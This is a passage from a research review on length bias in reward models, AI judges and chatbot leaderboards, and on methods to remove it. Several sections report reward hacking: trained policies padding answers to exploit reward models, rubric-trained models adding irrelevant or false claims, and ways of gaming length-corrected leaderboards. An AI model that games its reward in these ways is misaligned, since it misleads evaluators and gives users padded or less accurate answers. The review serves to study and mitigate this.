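Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the training stage. They tripled the KL penalty, discarded answers above a certain length, subtracted from the reward for length, and rescaled the rewards to keep them within a steady range. Each change shortened answers in at least one setting, but the answers were always longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than in standard training. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack, where the reward did not rise during training. Discarding long answers failed on Stack and RLCD.

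On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the rescaled model's answers to the standard model's 49 percent of the time. The extra hundred or so tokens had therefore made no detectable difference, even to judges that may themselves favour length. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the reward had produced padding, and not just fuller answers. On the other two datasets, rescaling lost to standard training, with win rates of 46 and 41 percent.

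They also changed the reward models' training data in three ways. First, they balanced it by length, discarding pairs so that, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. Second, they added mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to the right question counted as better than a good answer to a different question. Third, they trained only on pairs whose answers an earlier reward model could not easily distinguish. The next table shows how often each reward model agreed with the labels on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, and the correlation between its scores and length.

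| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Hard pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing the WebGPT data removed the link between reward and length, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance. The model trained on the unbalanced data may have learned little apart from length. But if the test pairs slightly favoured longer answers, as the rest of the data did, a reward model that ignored length would also lose some accuracy. Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

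Balancing worked very well on Stack. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57 percent of the time. This was the only run that shortened answers. The Stack result shows that preference training can improve answers without lengthening them, at least when the data contain something besides length to learn. Balancing barely changed RLCD's correlation.

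Adding mismatched pairs did not reduce accuracy, and it roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT. But a weaker correlation did not always produce shorter answers. On RLCD, the model trained this way averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 under the original reward.

### How a slight imbalance became a strong bias

The training algorithm alone can't explain the growth in length, which occurred when the reward favoured longer answers. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, also lengthened answers, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues used PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, answers didn't get longer. That reward model gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, probably because a brief refusal is often the most harmless reply.

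Yet the preference data favoured length only slightly. The longer answer was preferred 55.7 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers of the three, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length.

The correlation between reward and length measures how consistently they rise together, not how much reward each token adds. If a reward model learned only to add a thousandth of a point per token, its scores would correlate perfectly with length. A high correlation can therefore mean that a reward model has learned little else. WebGPT's results are consistent with this, since its full reward model was right only about six percentage points more often than the rule of picking the longer answer. The task was hard for people too, with WebGPT's own raters agreeing with each other 73 percent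 of the time.

To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded how far it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. When the model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether the label had preferred or rejected it.

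They conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is better, may have an outsized effect on what a reward model learns. But the pattern doesn't establish the cause, because any reward model that relied heavily on length would be confident about the same pairs. Removing the easy pairs is a more direct test. It reduced the correlation between length and reward a lot on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT.

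The mismatched pairs may be better evidence for the broader idea. They let the reward models learn whether an answer belonged to the question, which was easy to learn and had little to do with length, and the correlation with length fell on all three datasets. Length seems to dominate when nothing else in the data is as easy to learn.

Training the policy then magnifies the bias, as in the earlier example of raters who pick the longer answer six times in ten. By the same calculation, even WebGPT's 55.7 percent would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300 if training reached its optimum with Singhal and colleagues' standard KL penalty.

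Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar mismatch in newer reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and asked people which version was better. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models favoured it (+0.36).

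The reward models' training data also had only modest imbalances. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with most people on more than half of the jargon test pairs. This supports the view that small imbalances can grow, although the averages cover several features and don't isolate length.

### Whether the longer answers were better

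An example in Singhal and colleagues' appendix shows why the effect of length on reward is hard to separate from that of correctness. The prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added about a hundred words on magnets, glass, cups, salt and sand. A rater should prefer the second answer because it is correct, but most of its length has little to do with that. Because a reward model gives one score to the whole answer, the extra sentences get credit along with the correction.

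The paper doesn't count how often longer answers were also more accurate, and its win rates come from AI judges. AlpacaFarm found that these judges agreed with the majority of human raters 65 percent of the time, about as often as another person did, and that both the people and the judges preferred longer answers. Human raters might have produced similar win rates, but that agreement wouldn't show that the extra length was useful.

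Longer answers probably deserved some of their higher reward. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes part of their success to the fact that they usually contain more information. An AI judge with a list of points to look for may ignore length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a concise writer and one who used more than twice as many characters got almost the same average grade.

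The results for reward are more reliable than the win rates because they don't depend on the judges. On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the rise in score came with longer answers. But a higher score is not the same as higher quality, and OpenAI's summarization study, which used human raters, found that adjusting for length lowered a 70 percent win rate by only five points. The two studies are compatible because OpenAI's reward model detected improvements to a summary almost as reliably as people did, so its policy could earn reward without writing more.

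### Later and larger models

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that reward models often used length as a shortcut for predicting which answers people preferred, and that the longer outputs this encouraged were not necessarily more helpful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reported that answers from a model trained with ordinary PPO approached the maximum length it could generate, while a KL penalty kept them shorter.

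The growth also appears in more capable models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model. Its answers on a benchmark of difficult user requests grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward adjusted for length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to ordinary GRPO's. The improvement therefore didn't require doubling the length, at least as that benchmark measures it.

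But longer answers can also come from better training. *GIFT* (2025) compared a new training method with GRPO on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The new method produced longer answers at both sizes. With the larger model, its answers averaged 3,327 tokens, compared with 2,369 for GRPO. The new method also had a higher win rate, 61 percent to 53, on a benchmark that adjusts for length. If that adjustment works as intended, length alone does not explain the method's advantage.

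A chatbot's output can also grow in parts that the reward model doesn't score. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, length rose rapidly, but mostly in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and the reward model scored only the answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a reward, and compares it to how models work through a problem for longer to get a better result. Nvidia still considered some of the reasoning redundant and added a reward for brevity. Singhal and colleagues studied models that answered directly, so their explanation doesn't cover this growth.

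Developers have also tried replacing a single overall score with a rubric, a list of points that an answer should contain. This can reward length in a different way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with rubrics in which every item added points and none deducted them. The reward was

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

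where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if a language model acting as the grader finds that the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise. An extra claim might satisfy another item, but an irrelevant or false one costs nothing unless it spoils an item the answer had already satisfied.

Even with a strong grader, training made the answers more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Like the measure in Kerr's insurance office, the rubric measured only one kind of error. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric items rewarding the presence of content correlated with longer answers and lower overall ratings, but the correlation doesn't establish that the items caused either.

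Rubrics don't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on health questions cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and a version with human-written rubrics cut it to 425. Shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, according to the paper.

Reward models have changed since 2023, partly because developers now try to remove length bias, though they don't always succeed. The scores of the best of several corrected models in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still had a correlation of 0.468 with length, while *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs that some recent reward models overcorrect.

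## Length in the judgments of raters, AI judges and leaderboards

Reward models learn from people's choices to score longer answers higher, but those choices don't show whether people wanted the extra content or just took length as a sign of quality.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses votes from users of a chat application, who sometimes saw two anonymous answers to their own prompt side by side. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. But 2,000 tokens is several pages of text, so the shorter answer may often have left out something useful.

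The same users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they associated the wait with more careful thinking, though it acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. If the suggestion is right, people may also treat length as a sign of effort.

A better test would compare answers with the same content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, write that people often prefer the longer answer even when the content is the same. They cite two studies, but in one of them, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023), people chose between answers that differed in content as well as length. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to this test by using rewritten answers. On average, people slightly disfavoured the rewritten answers, but that average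 covers four features besides length.

Raters may also notice a short answer more easily than a false one. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and AI judges, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

Instructions can weaken the preference for length, as they seem to have done when OpenAI told raters of book summaries to treat length as a budget. Pay and time may also matter. WebGPT's raters, who worked slowly for an hourly wage, chose the longer answer slightly less often than the website users whose upvotes make up the Stack data, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap to either. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to raters paid by the hour and to raters paid per comparison, who earn more by deciding quickly.

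### AI judges and padded answers

Developers often use AI judges because they are cheap. Saito and colleagues paid about five cents for each GPT-4 judgment, compared with an estimated 75 cents for three minutes of a person's time.

They first had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer posts might have been better, so the researchers then compared its choices with people's on a public set of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. They defined the judge's bias as

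$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. But a positive number doesn't prove that a judge favors longer answers more than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, and a judge chooses it at random, also 60 percent of the time. The judge disagrees with 60 percent of the people who chose the shorter answer and 40 percent of those who chose the longer one, which gives a bias of 0.2.

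In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was supposed to call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The second column gives the same measure for formatting, where the judge compared a plain prose answer with the same content in headings, lists and bold type.

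| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

One line of the paper describes the length bias as negative for every model, which is inconsistent with its own figures. Claude's score comes from a difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence of a preference for brevity. An expansion that large may also add a helpful explanation, and then a tie isn't the right verdict. Still, the judges differed a lot on the same pairs. All five also chose a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88 percent of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude could ignore added text and still notice missing content.

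Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. Newer models, whose biases may differ, have since replaced all five judges.

AI models that judge recorded speech can have a length bias too. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested tended to pick the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems that produced the speech, because the bias mattered mainly in close comparisons and didn't favour any particular system. It could affect the ranking more if a developer deliberately made its system's answers longer.

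### AlpacaEval's win rate

A high place on a public leaderboard can bring a developer attention and customers, so the score that determines the ranking works as a unit of pay, even though nobody pays for it directly.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard scored models by their win rate on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo judging each answer against its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's score dramatically. The sentence told the model either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

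The table gives the resulting win rates in percent, with length-controlled rates in brackets.

| Model | Told to be concise | Standard | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 (41.9) | 50.0 (50.0) | 64.3 (51.6) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 (23.0) | 18.3 (23.7) | 24.6 (23.2) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 (21.6) | 15.8 (30.2) | 23.2 (33.8) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 (18.2) | 15.7 (25.3) | 24.4 (30.3) |

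When the only change was an instruction to give more detail, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3 percent of the time. The same instruction would have moved Claude 2.1 from below Mixtral's standard score to well above it.

The rates in brackets come from a correction by Dubois and colleagues, who estimated what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

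$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline model $b$ on prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does with the gap between two scores. The parameter $\theta$ is a model's general strength. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the effect of length for that model. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The last term accounts for how hard the prompt is for the baseline ($\gamma_x$) and how much that difficulty affects each model ($\psi$).

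Setting the two lengths equal makes the middle term zero. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all the prompts, as a percentage:

$$W_{\mathrm{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, with $\phi_m = 1$, and writes an answer one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the regression predicts a 68 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent at equal length.

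Several commercial models that wrote short answers rose in the rankings after the correction for length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. The models that fell the most were open models trained on preferences, such as Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, which wrote more than twice as much as that version of GPT-4 and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this pattern was consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias, though it doesn't show that anyone intended this.

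The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the comparison covered only 38 models and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking at that time still reflected voters' own preference for longer answers. If correcting for length brought the AI judge's verdicts closer to those votes, the judge had probably overvalued length even by the voters' standards.

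Correcting for length made a new kind of cheating possible. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length, so its win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced this to 12.2 percent, still over three times the original.

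A developer could still raise a model's length-controlled win rate by choosing the right length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending on the length it was told to aim for.

### Style control on Arena

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes, so each chatbot gets a strength score in much the same way that a reward model scores an answer. In August 2024 the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced a way to separate that score from style. It added four features to the regression: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For answers from models A and B,

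$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is the count for feature $k$, and $\gamma$ holds the effect of each feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens is hardly longer than one of 500, but one of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20.

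*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between equally strong models, a one-unit advantage on the rescaled length measure would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. The next table gives some models' ranks before and after the correction.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
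|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A modest change in score could explain Grok-2-mini's large fall in rank, because five models shared sixth place. Formatting also shifted GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus more than length did, despite its small coefficients. Those coefficients are probably small partly because heavily formatted answers tend to be long. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

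Length still affected rankings a year later. On Scale AI's leaderboard, controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third.

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the controlled version as the default for text in October 2026. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began adjusting some votes to correct for a preference for the left-hand answer and for an advantage to models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

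Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents, partly by what happens when people use them. These measures can also reward the wrong thing. One of them originally gave credit when an agent fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could assess, including those the agent got right the first time.

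### The version of Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared near the top of Arena's ranking, but the ranked version was not the one Meta had released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and updated its policies.

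The quoted statement shows that a large developer had built a version of its model to do well in this kind of comparison. It doesn't mention length, so it doesn't establish that longer answers won the votes.

Developers could also test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames on Arena, then called LMArena. The site gave them conversation data from the tests to help them improve. Arena makes money from evaluations, according to its *FAQ*, and in 2026 it announced that its revenue had reached an annual rate of 100 million dollars.

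*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical 2025 paper, drew attention to the scale of this private testing. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably partly luck. Arena replied that the error disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if more than ten models had been in testing at once, it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that had been tested anonymously.

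New votes can correct for luck, but a model built to please voters will keep winning them. Style control corrects for that advantage only on the features it includes.

### Whether length control penalises useful detail

Length control, like any comparison at equal length, can take away credit for useful content that longer answers tend to include. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

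Suppose model A beats model B 60 percent of the time and its answers are longer by one unit on Arena's scale. Subtracting the length effect of 0.249 reduces A's expected win rate to about 54 percent. This adjustment is fair if the extra text is padding. If the extra text consists of examples that readers needed, A loses credit for part of what made its answers better. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it includes the length of an answer but not its content.

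Researchers who measure discrimination want a decision not to depend on gender or race at all, but Saito and colleagues point out that a judge of writing should take wordiness into account. A score that ignored length completely would not penalise padding.

Length control brought AlpacaEval's AI-judged ranking closer to human votes, which is the best evidence that such control can improve a ranking. But Arena's style control adjusts the human votes themselves, so agreement with those votes can't show whether the adjustment is right. Agreement with an AI judge wouldn't show this either, since *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

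Arena publishes rankings with and without style control, so readers can decide whether they want length to count. The right choice may depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena made the version without style control the default for search, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating a length limit in the prompt. A model limited to 200 words has to choose the most useful details, and no later correction for length is needed. This works well for a benchmark, but most people don't give a chatbot a word limit, so answering them well includes judging how much to write.

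Developers may also respond to length control by exploiting other features. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features like length are partly informative about quality and overlap with one another, so removing one from a reward can shift optimization toward the rest. For instance, a leaderboard that discounts length but not confidence could encourage developers to make their models sound more certain.

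LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Arena could, for example, show some voters an answer as the model wrote it and others the same answer with padding. The difference in win rates would measure how much voters reward length when it adds nothing useful.

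## Removing length from reward models and preference optimization

Style control adjusts a leaderboard after people have voted, but a developer training a chatbot has to deal with length before the policy learns from a biased reward. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, which worked well on one dataset but left the reward model on another barely more accurate than chance. Researchers have since rewritten the training pairs, split the reward into separate scores, corrected the scores of finished reward models, and changed the objective of DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct.

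### Training pairs that differ in one respect

Balancing discards some pairs and leaves the rest unchanged, so the longer answer in a pair may still have more content. Kim and colleagues had a language model write new answers that changed either the content or the length, but not both. Drawing on research on cause and effect, they test whether length raises a score by asking what the score would have been if the same content had taken fewer words.

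They started with a public collection of 699,000 answer pairs, kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and drew 50,000 at random. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and repeated sentences. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing details or substituting different information. A classifier checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

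Kim and colleagues first use the rewrites to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores answer A, which has 300 words, above answer B, which has 100. They replace A with A′, which makes the same points in about 100 words. If B now scores higher, A had probably won because of its length. They make several rewrites for each pair and count the pair as length-biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse the ranking. By this test, 47 percent of the pairs were length-biased.

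The rewrites then become training data. For each length-biased pair, the reward model learns to score B above A′ and to score A above A″, a version of A with worse content. It can't use length to get these comparisons right, because the two answers in each are about equally long.

Kim and colleagues tested their retrained reward model on Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. It agreed with the voters 49.3 percent of the time, up from 24.9 percent for the original model. The retraining removed a strong bias against shorter answers, but the model still did no better than chance on these votes. Training only a small number of added parameters, which takes less compute, left agreement at 24.8 percent. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, the original and retrained models were both right about half the time, so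 neither was much good at recognising quality.

The policy trained with the corrected reward model still did much better. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,118 characters, compared with 2,048 under the original reward, and its length-controlled win rate against an older Meta chatbot rose from 19.0 to 37.2 percent. The ordinary win rate rose only from 28.5 to 32.6 percent, which means that much of the larger gain depends on how AlpacaEval adjusts for length. All of these models had 3 billion parameters, and the correction might do more harm to a more accurate reward model.

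The new labels are a weak point of the method. A reward model, not a person, ranked B over A′ once the lengths were equal, and that model was not reliable. Cutting A from 300 words to 100 could also remove something that had made people prefer it, if the classifier did not detect the loss.

### Separate scores for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the preference data alone and changed the reward model. Instead of a single output layer, ODIN has two, called "heads", one for a quality score $q$ and one for a length score $\ell$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the main parts of the training loss are

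$$-\log \sigma\big(q(y_w)+\ell(y_w)-q(y_l)-\ell(y_l)\big) \;+\; \lambda\Big(\big|\rho(q,|y|)\big| - \rho(\ell,|y|)\Big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores. In the second part, $|y|$ is the length of an answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and $\lambda$ is the weight on this part. The second part is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A further term discourages the two heads from using the same features. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

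Suppose the longer of two answers gets 0.5 for quality and 1.5 for length, and the shorter gets 0.8 and 0.7. The sums are 2.0 and 1.5, which correctly predict that raters chose the longer answer. But the policy learns only from the quality scores, which are higher for the shorter answer.

Chen and colleagues compared the best result each method could reach at a given answer length, so that no method could win just by producing longer answers. ODIN did better than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty. A stronger KL penalty also limited length growth, but it kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered the policy's scores.

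Kim and colleagues, who had a competing method, got worse results from ODIN. When they reimplemented it on their 3-billion-parameter model, answers shrank to 1,026 characters, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0 percent before reinforcement learning to 12.2 percent. They may have tuned ODIN less carefully than their own method.

Shen and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023, using a small model to absorb the bias while a larger one learned the rest. More recently, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* replaced the correlation with a classifier, because a correlation coefficient can miss nonlinear relationships. The classifier is trained to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation of them. The reward model's loss goes up when the classifier succeeds, so training pushes it to stop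 representing length.

A quality score that ignores length cannot penalize a 300-word answer when the user asked for 100 words. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that fine-tuned language models struggle to follow explicit length instructions, even though length strongly affects how models score answers. An ordinary reward mixes whether people prefer what an answer says with whether its length meets the user's requirement. Their response-conditioned version of the Bradley–Terry model uses additional training data to separate the two. They apply it to reward models and DPO, and report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions. Many prompts state no length, though, and for those the reward model still has to infer how much the user wants to read.

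### Correcting scores after training

Many developers use a reward model that someone else has trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct its scores without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of two parts,

$$r(y) = r^{*}(y) + b(|y|)$$

where $r^{*}$ is the score the answer deserves and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on its length. They also assume that long answers are on average no better than short ones. If so, any difference between the typical scores of long and short answers must come from the bonus. The corrected gap between two answers is

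$$\hat{\Delta} = r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \big(\hat{r}(|y_1|) - \hat{r}(|y_2|)\big)$$

where $\hat{r}(n)$ is the typical score of an answer of length $n$.

The method estimates the typical score at each length by local regression. For 300 words, it fits a straight line through the scored answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes the line's value at 300. Doing this at every length lets the estimates follow a curve. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores were far from the curve.

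The next table gives an invented example in which the typical score is 1.0 at 100 words, 2.2 at 300 and 2.3 at 500. The last column shows a simpler correction, a fixed penalty of 0.006 points per word, the rate at which typical scores rise between 100 and 300 words.

| Answer | Words | Score | Typical score at that length | Calibrated score | Score after fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
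| B | 300 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 500 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

B originally scored 0.9 higher than A. But answers of B's length usually score 1.2 higher than answers of A's length, so calibration puts A ahead by 0.3. A and C each beat the typical answer of their length by 0.6, so calibration ranks them equal. The fixed penalty ranks C last because it keeps deducting points at lengths where the reward model adds almost none for extra length.

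Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models. Scores on RewardBench rose by 3.1 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −1.0 to 9.2. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character also raised scores, by 2.2 points on average, but it had no effect on one of the reward models they used to rank chatbots. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that is large for one can be negligible for another.

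They also used calibrated scores to choose training pairs for DPO. For each prompt, the reward model scored five answers, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. With the original scores, training lengthened answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B from an average of 1,967 characters to 2,404. With calibrated scores, the average was 1,867 characters, and the length-controlled win rate was 51.4 percent, compared with 41.8 percent with the original scores.

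Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran a similar experiment with the same reward model and chatbot. Calibration again shortened the answers, from 2,368 characters to 1,929. The length-controlled win rate rose by only about five points, and the ordinary win rate fell from 49.7 to 47.1 percent.

Like style control, calibration can take away credit that long answers deserve. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bonus, but the developer has to decide how much to subtract.

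### Fitting a curve and retraining

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also estimate how the score depends on length, but then use the estimate to retrain the reward model. They first train it in the ordinary way, so that it picks up the bias. A second, very small model is given only the length of each answer and learns to produce a number $\hat{r}$ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. The two models then take turns, with eight training steps each. During its turn, the reward model minimizes

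$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r,\hat{r})\big|$$

The reward model therefore has to keep predicting people's preferences while making its scores unrelated to anything that length alone can predict. On its next turn, the small model searches for any remaining dependence on length.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for longer answers. A fixed penalty per token can't match that shape. Zhao and colleagues group local regression with the methods that assume a straight line, but this seems unfair, since a series of local lines can follow a curve.

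The next table shows how often reward models built on Google's Gemma2-9B agreed with the labels on new pairs, in percent.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Bias fitting | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Bias fitting hardly changes overall accuracy. It raises accuracy by almost 19 points on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and lowers it by almost 12 where they preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues argue that this loss is not a real decline, because a model that always picked the longer answer would get all of those pairs right without assessing their content. They are right about such a model, but people presumably preferred some of the longer answers on merit, and the corrected model now gets more of these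 wrong.

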